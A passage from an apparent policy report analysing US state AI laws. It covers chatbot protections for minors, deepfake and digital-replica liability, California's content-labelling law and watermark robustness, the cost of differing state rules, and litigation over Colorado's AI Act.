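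OpenAI supported the law. After the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, it had already announced parental controls, including alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Parsons (2026), in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law*, explains that companies generally prefer all their competitors to face the same requirements. A company that has already paid for safeguards loses little when the state requires them.

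### When SB 243 took effect

Nearly all of SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, the start date given in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from 'unregulated' AI chatbots*. CCIA's 2025 report dates the law to July 2027, as does the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from EPIC, a privacy group. In the statute, that date applies only to the duty to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The other sections have no delayed start, so they took effect on the usual date for California laws, the 1 January after signing. Even TechNet told legislators in 2026 that the core duties were "newly in effect".

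Adam's Law deletes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors, which were to disclose that the chatbot is AI, give the three-hour reminders and take reasonable measures against sexual content. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties do not begin until 1 July.

As the text stands, children in California will have fewer specific protections for those six months. The suicide protocol and the duty to identify a chatbot that users could mistake for a person will remain in force. TechNet had complained that the two laws would overlap, and legislators may have created the gap while fixing the overlap. They could close the gap with a short bill early in 2027.

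### A tutoring chatbot in four states

Suppose a startup sells families a maths tutor built on a general-purpose language model. The tutor greets students by name, remembers their mistakes, and will chat about their day if they bring it up. In autumn 2027, it has 15-year-old users in California, Connecticut, Georgia and Oregon.

| State | Does the law cover the tutor? | What needs the most attention |
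|---|---|---|
| California | Probably, because it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Time limits, and memory switched off by default |
| Connecticut | Very likely, unless an exception applies | Whether harmful conversations are reasonably foreseeable |
| Georgia | Probably, even when it is embedded in another platform | Escalation when signs of a crisis are severe or repeated |
| Oregon | Probably, for much the same reasons as in California | Clinical advice on repeated suicidal messages, and private lawsuits |

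In California, the startup might argue that its product falls under the exception for productivity tools. That exception covers bots used solely for the listed purposes, so the small talk would weaken that argument. Adam's Law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot exclusively for education but has no similar exemption for a tutor sold to families.

The memory rule would affect the tutor more than the time limits would. By default, the tutor could not use earlier conversations with a 15-year-old, although remembering past mistakes is much of what makes a tutor useful. The statute allows for user preferences, including "educational settings", so the tutor could probably remember that the student is taking algebra. It is more doubtful that it could remember the errors made in last week's conversation. A parent could switch memory on, but would first need a linked account.

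Connecticut is harder to plan for because its test covers interactions that include "offering mental health services". If a student writes that everything feels hopeless, a general-purpose model may respond with something like counselling. The startup would need to check for such responses and block them before offering the tutor to minors there.

According to Engine, Georgia would not exempt the tutor just because it is part of a larger school platform. The startup would have little duty to estimate users' ages if the tutor could not produce sexual content. In Oregon, the startup should have a clinician help design the response to a student who mentions suicide again after receiving a crisis number.

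One product could probably satisfy all four states if it identified itself as AI, discussed only maths, used California's default settings everywhere and referred anyone in distress to human help. It might fall outside some of the definitions, since it would do little to meet social needs. Students would lose a friendlier tutor, which seems a small loss, although a student who wanted to talk about being bullied would get only a referral. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by exempting tutors that stay on their subject, as California already exempts video game characters that stay on theirs.

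### Free speech, privacy, access and lawsuits

Free speech is the broadest legal objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case that CCIA helped bring, the Supreme Court's majority generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial choices even when algorithms carry them out. Chatbot companies can argue that their products' answers deserve similar protection. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reply that a language model generates text that no human has chosen, citing Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that protection weakens as technology separates the output from human expression. But regulating a machine's output can also infringe people's rights, including those of users who want to receive it.

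The most relevant ruling came in a Florida lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had developed a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, the judge rejected the company's First Amendment defence and let the case proceed as a product liability claim. The parties later settled. The ruling helps the states, but it came from a trial judge in a suit for damages, so it does not determine whether a legislature may ban whole categories of output in advance.

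The committee staff also argued that the bill generally targets things an adult could get into legal trouble for saying to a child. That is true of sexual content and encouraging suicide, but the final law also covers flattery "disproportionate to the context" and claims of a special understanding of the child, which adults can normally say legally. The American Innovators Network, a startup group, had warned that an earlier ban on excessive sycophancy was vague enough to invite censorship. The final wording is more concrete, but companies will still have to guess how much praise is too much. The requirements to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users to a crisis line are easier to defend, and a court could strike down the flattery rule while leaving them in place.

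Age checks create a different problem, because a company may have to collect information about every user to protect some of them. SB 243 avoided this by protecting only users whom the company knew to be minors. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* points out that the law did not explain how a company should find out whether a user is a minor. A company could therefore limit its duties by not asking.

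Adam's Law relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device. Parents set the age when they configure the device, and the chatbot company receives only a bracket, such as 13 to 16. The signal is much less intrusive than asking for identity documents, but a child who borrows an adult's laptop may pass as an adult. The company can instead treat every user as a child. Checking ages through app stores also carries some legal risk, since a federal judge has blocked the Texas law that required it.

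Data retention raises a privacy concern beyond age checks. When a child's conversations indicate serious self-harm, Adam's Law can require the company to keep them for at least three years. An earlier version would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default. Keeping the conversations helps a family find out what happened if a child dies, but it also lets a company hold a child's most sensitive messages for years while the child is alive.

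Some children could lose services that help them. TechNet objected that a two-hour limit might suit a companion chatbot but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school work. In California, parents can raise the limit, which answers the objection for most families. But a teenager whose parents won't link an account can't change the default settings.

Companies can also avoid most duties under Adam's Law by excluding children, as Character.AI already has. That may be the best result for a chatbot designed for romance, but excluding children from a general assistant would cause the loss of access that Newsom said he wanted to prevent. The outcome will depend largely on whether large companies decide that young users are worth the cost of complying. OpenAI's support for the law is a modest sign that it thinks they are.

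Adam's Law is narrower than critics of private lawsuits suggest, though the fear of lawsuits is reasonable. A child must have suffered actual harm, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress. SB 243's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation are easier to use against a company, though they also require an injury.

Public prosecutors may be the larger financial threat because they can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation. A mistake affecting 200 children could cost $1 million, as much as a first violation of a frontier-model law. A startup with thousands of young users could face a penalty far greater than its revenue, although a court could order less.

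Chatbot companies would still face lawsuits if these laws had no private right of action. The Setzer and Raine families both sued before California had any companion chatbot law. Another law Newsom signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by claiming that an AI system acted autonomously, according to a summary by the Governor of California (2025). Clear statutory duties could also help a careful company by giving it a standard to cite when a family alleges negligence.

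## Who is responsible for digital replicas, deepfakes and unlabelled AI content

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI to show a person doing or saying something they never did. Usually a person outside the AI company decided whom to imitate and why. Legislators therefore have more parties to choose from when they assign liability for a deepfake than when a company's own chatbot writes messages that harm a child.

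If a schoolboy uses a "nudification" website to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude and posts it on a social network, the law could hold responsible the boy, the company that runs the website, or the social network. It could also hold responsible the firms that host the website or process its payments. For imitations used in advertising, Washington and California put liability mainly on whoever uses the fake, as CCIA recommends. For sexual deepfakes and labelling, legislators have also put duties on companies.

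### Wrongdoers and toolmakers

CCIA wants deepfake laws to target wrongdoers. Similarly, it says in *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that liability for digital replicas should focus on people who knowingly violate someone's rights. In its 2026 statement, CCIA asks more vaguely for safeguards that hold "appropriate actors" accountable.

There are good reasons to hold the user responsible first. A voice-cloning program can dub a film or restore a voice to someone who has lost theirs, and its developer often can't tell whether the person being imitated has agreed. A developer that had to pay for every misuse would probably refuse many requests for lawful satire. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it can't see or refuse requests made to the downloaded copies.

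The opposing argument is that a toolmaker can stop many wrongdoers at once. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026) supports this fairly well with its evidence on sexual deepfakes. People visited some of the most popular nudification sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024. Prosecutors could pursue only a tiny fraction of those visitors, but San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 sites in a single case that August.

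Many of the wrongdoers are also children. The committee quotes reports of boys in several states using these apps on photographs of female classmates. A 14-year-old has little money to pay damages, and a criminal record may be harsher than even the victim's family wants.

Each side is right about a different kind of tool. A nudification site has almost no lawful use, so little is lost if liability forces it to close. A general image generator has many lawful uses, so a sensible rule would base liability on whether its developer took reasonable precautions, such as blocking sexual images of identifiable people. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 makes a similar distinction by letting people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. CCIA contrasts "bad actors" with developers and companies, so it is unclear how it would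 classify a company whose whole business is the abuse.

California considered a much lighter duty for toolmakers. The California Legislature's *SB 11 (Ashby)* (2025) would have required companies offering replica tools to warn users that they could be liable for unlawful use. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill over the warning requirement. A warning is easy to provide, but it would hardly deter someone who intended to commit fraud.

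### Voices and likenesses in advertising

Senator Angelique Ashby revived the idea in 2026 as SB 1111, without the warning, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. California already let people sue anyone who knowingly used their voice or likeness on products or in adverts without consent. The new law specifies that this includes a digital replica, meaning a highly realistic computer-generated representation readily identifiable as a particular person, according to CalMatters' *SB 1111*. Victims can claim statutory damages, their actual losses, the user's profits, punitive damages and legal fees.

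SB 1111 also makes it false impersonation to use a replica with intent to impersonate someone, including under the offence of taking money meant for the person impersonated. It may change civil law less, mostly removing doubt about what was already covered. Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025), a law firm's note, says that an earlier law, SB 683, had already extended liability to digital replicas and let courts order people to stop using them.

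Ashby presented the bill as a remedy for victims of deepfakes, most of them women shown in sexually explicit images. But the right to sue covers only products and advertising, so it helps these victims less than this suggests. A girl whose classmate shares a fake nude of her would have to rely on another law, or persuade a prosecutor that the classmate had impersonated her online to harm her.

Two weeks before signing SB 1111, Newsom signed SB 1050, which requires a clear disclosure when an advert prominently features a "synthetic performer". According to *California Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the term means an AI-made performer who seems human but is not identifiable as a specific real person. Advertisers who use a replica of a real person need that person's permission. The advertising industry opposed SB 1050, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary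 commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

Neither law holds a toolmaker liable for a customer's advert, so neither creates the kind of liability CCIA warns about. Senator Becker's proposed Digital Dignity Act came closer. It would have required large platforms that both create and host AI content to give people a way to remove unauthorised replicas of themselves.

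Washington's SB 5886, in force since June 2026, also focuses on the user. The state already barred people from using someone's name, voice or likeness without consent, and the new law adds a "forged digital likeness" to the list, according to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the law protects everyone, whether or not they are famous or their identity has commercial value. The civil penalty is $3,000, and victims can recover for harm such as distress even if nobody made a profit, according to the tracking site BillTrack50. This helps ordinary people, who would otherwise struggle to show that a stolen voice had cost them money.

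The two states' definitions differ slightly. Washington's covers fakes that are indistinguishable from the real thing, while California's covers those that are highly realistic and identifiable. A rather mechanical clone that friends would still recognise might break California's law but not Washington's. An advertiser that gets the person's consent complies with both.

How long publicity rights last after death could vary more between states. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* reports that several states were considering extending these rights, which currently last 10 to 20 years, to as long as 100 years. A film studio would then have to check which state's law applied to each dead actor.

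Although CCIA supports pursuing wrongdoers, in 2025 it opposed bills on digital replicas or the right of publicity in Georgia, Massachusetts, New Mexico and Virginia. Its lobbying table does not include the reasons, and some of those bills may have applied to others besides the user.

### Sexual deepfakes

Since 2019, California has let people depicted in deepfake pornography sue anyone who intentionally creates or discloses it without their consent. AB 621, which Newsom signed in 2025, expressly applies that law to nudification websites. Under AB 621, a firm can also become liable if it keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving notice of what the site does.

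AB 621 can reach a site whose owner is anonymous or abroad through the site's suppliers, with little burden on them. A web host does not have to inspect all its customers, because its duty begins only when someone sends it evidence. The site can look for another host, but each move takes time and money. AB 621 also fits CCIA's principle better than most company liability does, since a supplier that continues to serve the site after notice is acting knowingly.

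The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act also relies on notice, but applies it to platforms. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image, real or AI-made, of someone without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to offer a way to report such images. They must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

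For the girl at school, this is probably the most useful of the laws, because she doesn't have to identify the boy or hire a lawyer. But it applies only once the image is online, and a whole school can see it before the 48-hour deadline. The deadline could also lead platforms to remove lawful images without checking, since the Act protects them for removals made in good faith. The Act places no duty on the company whose tool made the image.

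### California's labelling law

A label can help viewers recognise a fake whoever is to blame for it. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed its start to August 2026 and added duties for other businesses. The committee's staff describe the plan as having three steps: label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display the labels prominently online. After further changes in 2026, the duties are as follows:

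| Who | Main duty | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that make generative AI systems available to the public in California | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that checks for it | 2 August 2026 |
| Online platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect information about origin, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| Sites that host AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
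| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Offer hidden disclosures in recordings, switched on by default | 1 January 2028 |

The hidden disclosure contains the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or only altered it. Minor edits such as cropping do not count as alterations.

At first the Act applied only to AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users, and their makers also had to offer a visible label. Those rules applied for 59 days, until SB 1000 took effect on 30 September. SB 1000 removed both the threshold and the visible-label requirement, according to the text published by CalMatters, a news organisation. The governor's office called this "strengthening" the Act. The Act does now cover more companies, but they no longer have to offer a label that viewers can see.

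Under SB 1000, a two-person startup with a public image generator now has the same basic duty as Google. It can send users to another company's checking tool instead of building its own. But the penalty is $5,000 per violation and each day counts separately, so a fault left for 30 days could cost $150,000. CCIA's summary of its 2026 report does not mention SB 1000, although the law would be a better example of a burden on small companies than the frontier-model laws.

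In 2025, CCIA said bills of this kind would require a mark on "any AI-generated content" and penalise content published without one. Its only example was AB 853, which does neither. The Act does not require labels on text or penalise people for posting unlabelled pictures.

Labelling rules elsewhere may not add much work for companies that already comply with California's. New York has a law similar to SB 1050 on synthetic performers in adverts. Senator Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the chairs of a working group on the European code as saying that the European Union's marking rules are aligned with California's. A company that sells in both California and the European Union can therefore probably use much of the same system.

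### How labels work, and how people remove them

Companies can attach a label to a file or embed it in the content. An attached label is metadata, information stored alongside the picture or sound. The best-known standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and works roughly like this:

1. The software that makes a picture writes a record of how and when it did so.
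2. It calculates a short code from the picture's data and adds the code to the record.
3. It signs the record with a cryptographic key.
4. A checking tool later recalculates the code and verifies the signature. If someone has changed the picture or the record, they no longer match.

This makes tampering evident, but anyone can avoid the check by deleting the record, for example with a screenshot. According to the technology news site TechInformed, C2PA itself says people can remove the metadata.

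A watermark is part of the content. The generator changes the pixels or the sound slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find. A good watermark survives a screenshot, and it can hold an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the deleted record. A text watermark makes the model favour certain words in a secret pattern. The detector needs a fair amount of text to find the pattern, and paraphrasing can destroy it.

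Research from 2025 gives considerable support to CCIA's claim that watermarks are easily removed and work poorly for text and audio. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked image watermarks by disrupting the frequency patterns that carry robust watermarks. The attack needed no access to the detector and reduced even the best scheme's detection rate to 43 per cent. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarks against 22 types of removal attack, and no watermark survived every attack.

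These experiments measure what a determined person can do, but most people who share a fake aren't trying to hide anything and won't run special software on it first. A watermark that fails one attack out of 22 may still survive a social network's ordinary compression. "Easily removed" is therefore accurate for metadata but somewhat too strong for the better watermarks. CCIA's point about text is sound, but it doesn't apply to California's Act, which doesn't cover text.

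The research complicates the Act's requirement that the hidden disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. If no audio watermark can resist every attack, a voice company has to guess how much resistance is enough, and it could face penalties of $5,000 a day if a court disagrees. The legislature conceded in its findings for SB 1000 that "AI provenance technology is still developing". CCIA would have a stronger case if it challenged this uncertainty instead of labelling itself.

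As of August 2026, nothing in the Act prohibited distributing software that removes labels, and an earlier bill that would have banned such tools had failed, according to ComplexDiscovery. In September, the governor's office announced a law "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", but this seems to refer to AB 2713, whose enacted text binds only large platforms rather than sellers of removal tools. Watermark removers have some honest uses, such as testing watermarks, but a ban on marketing them for deception would do little harm to those uses.

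### A cloned voice in a fraudulent advert

Suppose that in March 2027 a fraudster uses a commercial voice generator to clone the voice of a financial adviser in Spokane, Washington, from a recorded talk. He pays a large social network to run a video advert in which the cloned voice recommends a fake investment fund. A retired man in Sacramento sees the advert and loses $20,000.

| Law | Does it apply? | Who could be liable |
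|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5886 | Yes, if the clone is good enough | The fraudster |
| California SB 1111, right to sue | Probably, since the advert ran in California | The fraudster |
| California SB 1111, false impersonation | Yes, if prosecutors can prove his intent | The fraudster |
| California SB 1050 | No, because the voice is identifiable as a real person's | Nobody |
| AB 621 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act | No, because the advert is not sexual | Nobody |
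| California AI Transparency Act | Yes | The voice company or the social network, if either neglected its own duties |

The adviser has a strong claim over the use of her voice, but she may never find the man she would sue. The retired man cannot bring that claim because the right to her voice belongs to her. He would have to sue the same man for ordinary fraud, and would have the same difficulty finding him.

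Both of them might then turn to the social network, which is easy to find and can pay damages. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, with an exception for intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes a state right to one's own voice. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Washington and California, has held that it does not, so the adviser's claim would probably fail. She can ask the network to take the advert down, but no 48-hour deadline applies.

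The labelling law might have helped earlier. If the voice company had embedded a disclosure that followed a recognised standard, and it had remained intact, the network would have had to show viewers that AI had made the audio, and the retired man might have noticed. If the fraudster had removed the disclosure, the network would have had nothing to show, and both companies would have complied with the Act. If the voice company had never embedded one, government lawyers could seek penalties from it, but the Act would not compensate the man.

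The voice company could have prevented this fraud quite cheaply by asking the speaker to read a random sentence aloud, and checking that the voices matched, before cloning the voice. A fraudster with only a recorded talk would fail this check. Some fraudsters might then switch to a model they can run on their own computers, but that takes more skill and others would give up. None of the laws in the table requires such a check. In commercial voice cloning, the toolmaker is often what CCIA calls the "party best positioned to prevent harm".

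## What differing state laws cost companies

CCIA's main economic claim is that inconsistent state rules raise compliance costs and make it harder to develop new technology. This is very likely true to some degree, because a company has more to do to comply with five laws than with one. But CCIA doesn't estimate the added cost, and none of the estimates cited here isolates the cost of differing AI laws. Most of them measure the cost of strict regulation, much of which a strict federal law would also impose.

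### The cost of a rule and the cost of a difference

A company that has to explain its automated decisions must pay someone to write the explanations, and it would pay that under a federal law too. Only the extra work of dealing with several laws counts as a cost of fragmentation. That work can include:

- **Legal review.** Lawyers must read each law and decide whether it covers the product.
- **Separate versions.** Engineers may have to build different notices, settings or features for different states.
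- **Duplicate reports.** Staff may have to send similar information to several offices, in different formats or by different dates.
- **Uncertain liability.** Officials and courts in different states may interpret similar words differently, so a company may buy more insurance or delay a product.

Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants in five states. The figures here are invented. Analysing a law costs $5,000, building a process that complies with it costs $60,000, and each state requires a yearly report that costs $3,000. Adapting the process to another state's law costs $20,000. The company could instead spend $75,000 on one process strict enough for all five states.

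| Invented example, first year | Legal review | Process | Reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national law | $5,000 | $60,000 | $3,000 | $68,000 |
| Five identical state laws | $5,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $80,000 |
| Five different laws, one strict process | $25,000 | $75,000 | $15,000 | $115,000 |
| Five different laws, five versions | $25,000 | $140,000 | $15,000 | $180,000 |

The company would choose the strict process and spend $115,000. A national law would save it $47,000, so differing state laws would account for less than half of its spending. The saving would fall to $32,000 if Congress adopted the strictest version of each duty, because the company would still need the $75,000 process.

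The example leaves out uncertain liability, which is hard to price. For a cautious company it could be the largest cost of all.

### When one process can serve every state

Following the strictest rule everywhere works well when states require the same thing to different degrees. For example, a frontier developer can use the shortest reporting deadline in all three states. This approach is harder with chatbots because, as Tobey and colleagues found, the laws differ in both the products they cover and the duties they impose.

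Sometimes no single law is the strictest. California and Colorado both have rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and both sets apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them:

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Those that decide without meaningful human involvement | Those that make, guide or assist a decision and materially influence it |
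| Notice before use | Detailed, including how to opt out | Short, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a decision | Information about how the system reached its output, on request | An explanation of any adverse outcome |
| Human alternative | An opt-out or a human appeal, with some exceptions | Human review, where commercially reasonable |

According to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), California also requires companies to complete a privacy assessment before using such a system for a significant decision, while Colorado requires developers to supply documentation. Following one state's rules would not be enough for a company covered by both.

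A company could still build one process for both California and Colorado. Applicants would get California's detailed notice at the start and Colorado's explanation if they were rejected, and they could appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. This would cost more than complying in either state alone, but probably less than running two systems.

A company may also be able to spend less by having a person review the tool's output. California's rules on automated decisions don't cover the tool if that person understands it, analyses its output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. The company would then mainly have to satisfy Colorado's law, which still applies when a tool helps a person decide.

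A single strict process cannot remove every cost of differing laws, because a company must still send a report or fee to each office that requires one. Such a process also fails when one state requires what another forbids, such as keeping a record that the other state requires the company to delete. The three frontier-model laws do not conflict in this way.

Following the strictest state's rule everywhere can also make a product worse in states without that rule. A maths tutor, for example, might not be allowed to remember a student's earlier mistakes. A company could offer separate versions, but it would need to know where its users are. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that startups cannot easily keep their products out of individual states. That argument is persuasive for a model that anyone can download, but less so for hiring software,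 since an employer usually knows where the job is.

A strict process also can't settle what a law means. Colorado's draft rules of October 2026 would presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if a reviewer saw its output and the decision matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the rule confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if the reviewer reached the same answer independently, although the company could rebut it with evidence of that independence. Companies can avoid the doubt by treating every such decision as covered, but they would then send some notices that the law doesn't require.

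### What the published estimates measure

Several estimates in this debate come from groups that oppose broad state AI laws or want a federal law. In *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) modelled the effects of Colorado's 2024 AI Act for the Common Sense Institute, a research group founded by business and community leaders that promotes free enterprise. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended that work nationwide for the US Chamber of Commerce. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours a federal framework, modelled the effect of strict AI rules on Florida.

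California commissioned the official estimate from economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University, who assessed the state's draft privacy regulations. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* examines their work. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small and medium-sized technology companies, uses a figure from a study funded by the European Union.

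| Estimate | What it covers | Main assumption or method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues | Six Colorado industries that use AI, under the 2024 Act | Production costs rise by 1 per cent | About 40,000 fewer jobs and over $4 billion less GDP in 2030 |
| Crenshaw and Richards | Colorado's 2024 requirements applied nationwide | Productivity falls by 1 per cent | Up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less GDP by 2030 |
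| James Madison Institute | Strict AI rules that affect Florida | Businesses become 1 per cent less efficient, and workers less productive | $38 billion less economic activity and 54,000 fewer jobs a year |
| California's assessment | Draft rules on automated decisions | 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time per business | $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year |
| The App Association | An AI system subject to regulation | Figure taken from the EU-funded study | Compliance makes up 17.22 per cent of the cost of building it |

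The three largest estimates all assume a loss of 1 per cent. An economic model can estimate the effects of production costs rising by that much, but it can't establish that Colorado's Act would have raised them. Young and colleagues say they chose the figure to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do serious damage. If the true increase were a tenth of 1 per cent, the losses would presumably be about a tenth as large.

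Writing for the US Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards say the Common Sense Institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" from the law. In the institute's key findings, the 1 per cent is an assumed rise in production costs, so the Chamber seems to have presented an assumption as a result. The institute also modelled the cost of complying in personnel decisions alone and got a far smaller estimate, a loss of 1,480 jobs and $171 million of GDP in 2030.

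The Chamber's national estimate appears under the heading "Quantifying the Patchwork's Economic Toll", but it assumes that Colorado's requirements apply everywhere, so it doesn't isolate the cost of differing state laws. The model would have produced the same loss if Congress had enacted Colorado's 2024 Act as the single national rule. The Florida estimate has a similar problem, because it assumes strict rules without measuring how much they differ.

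California's assessment is more useful because readers can check the hours and wages behind it. The economists multiplied the two, so a company that thinks 240 hours is too low can explain which task takes longer. For the privacy risk assessments in the same draft, they assumed 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* objects that many small companies would have to hire consultants. The same 120 hours would cost $17,760 at the $148 an hour it gives for cybersecurity consultants.

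That is a reasonable criticism. The analysis also used three chatbots to estimate costs as compliance officers would, and their estimates were mostly higher than the state's. These estimates are much weaker evidence than a company's time records would be.

The California economists expected yearly costs after the first year to be 15 to 30 per cent of first-year costs, so most of the expense would come from setting up a process. A second state with the same rule would add little expense, but a state with a different rule could make a company repeat part of the set-up. This gives some support to CCIA's argument, although the economists were not studying differences between states and their figures predate California's final rules of October 2025.

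Surveys add little evidence about these costs. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about the litigation and compliance costs of conflicting state and local AI laws, but that figure only measures worry. A third said they would reduce their use of AI if they had to comply with regulations like Colorado's and California's, but that result would be just as relevant to a national rule.

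Research on privacy law suggests that uniform rules can also reduce investment and the number of new products. Young and colleagues cite studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies across the European Union. After it took effect, monthly venture capital deals fell by 17 to 26 per cent relative to the United States, and another study found that the entry of new mobile apps halved. A study of companies subject to several US state privacy laws would offer a closer analogy to differing state AI laws.

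CCIA has also objected to a federal AI rule as a heavy burden, even though companies would have had only one set of federal reports to file. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of advanced models to report quarterly. It estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. CCIA, TechNet and the US Chamber all replied that the estimate was much too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*.

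Engine argues that inconsistency between state laws hurts startups more than any one law does. Testing that would require comparing companies subject to several different laws with similar companies subject to matching laws. Part of such a study will be possible once the California and Colorado rules take effect in January 2027, especially if companies record how much of their California compliance work they can reuse in Colorado.

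### Small firms and legal thresholds

Compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of revenue from small firms. At $32,810, the top of California's official range, the cost would be about 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $28 million and 6.6 per cent for one that earns $500,000.

Thresholds can spare small firms most of this cost, as the $500 million revenue test does in the frontier-model laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

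Most coffee shops would not meet any of these tests, which weakens one of the US Chamber's examples. Crenshaw and Richards say that California's new rules will cost small businesses in the state nearly $16,000 a year, and that a local coffee shop owner will therefore hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. The $16,000 also includes the cost of privacy and cybersecurity requirements. In the official assessment of the draft rules, cybersecurity audits made up more than half of all first-year costs, and automated decisions about a quarter.

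The Chamber's concern applies better to Colorado. The 2024 Act exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessment requirements, according to S&P Global. Its replacement has no size threshold and covers non-profits. A ten-person company that uses AI to choose whom to interview will have to give notice and explain rejections. But the duties are lighter than under the old law, and companies that use AI only for tasks such as spell-checking or summarising documents have none.

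Even an exempt firm may pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, and may have to check again as it grows. Checking is harder when thresholds differ between states. This is probably the best version of the small-business argument, because the firm bears a cost even though no state wanted to regulate it.

### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024, but with reservations. He warned that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it. The Act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, those used in important decisions about people, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In practice, that meant several kinds of work:

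- Developers had to document their systems' training data, limitations and risks, and how they had evaluated them.
- Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year.
- Deployers also had to tell people about the use of AI, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal.
- Companies had to notify the attorney general if they found that a system had discriminated.

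A violation could cost up to $20,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2024).

The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, then used a special session to delay the law until 30 June 2026. In October 2025, Polis appointed a working group of AI developers, businesses, and labour and advocacy groups, which released a revised framework in March 2026, according to Center Forward. Colorado was therefore already preparing to replace the Act when xAI sued on 9 April.

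xAI brought six constitutional claims, which included free speech, equal protection and the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that limits states' power to burden trade between them. The United States joined the case on 24 April, as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. The Justice Department argued that the Act violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This was an objection to what the law required, and it would apply equally to a federal law with the same text.

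The court has not ruled on any of these claims. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI and the federal government to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. The pause covers the 2024 Act and any law that replaced it in the same session. It lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement during the case.

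Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists xAI's deadline for requesting the injunction as 11 June 2026, but the order gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules. If officials adopt them on the last day the law allows, 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to file. Companies will then have new duties before the attorney general, the only official who can enforce them, is free to do so. As written, the order also prevents him from later pursuing violations committed during the pause.

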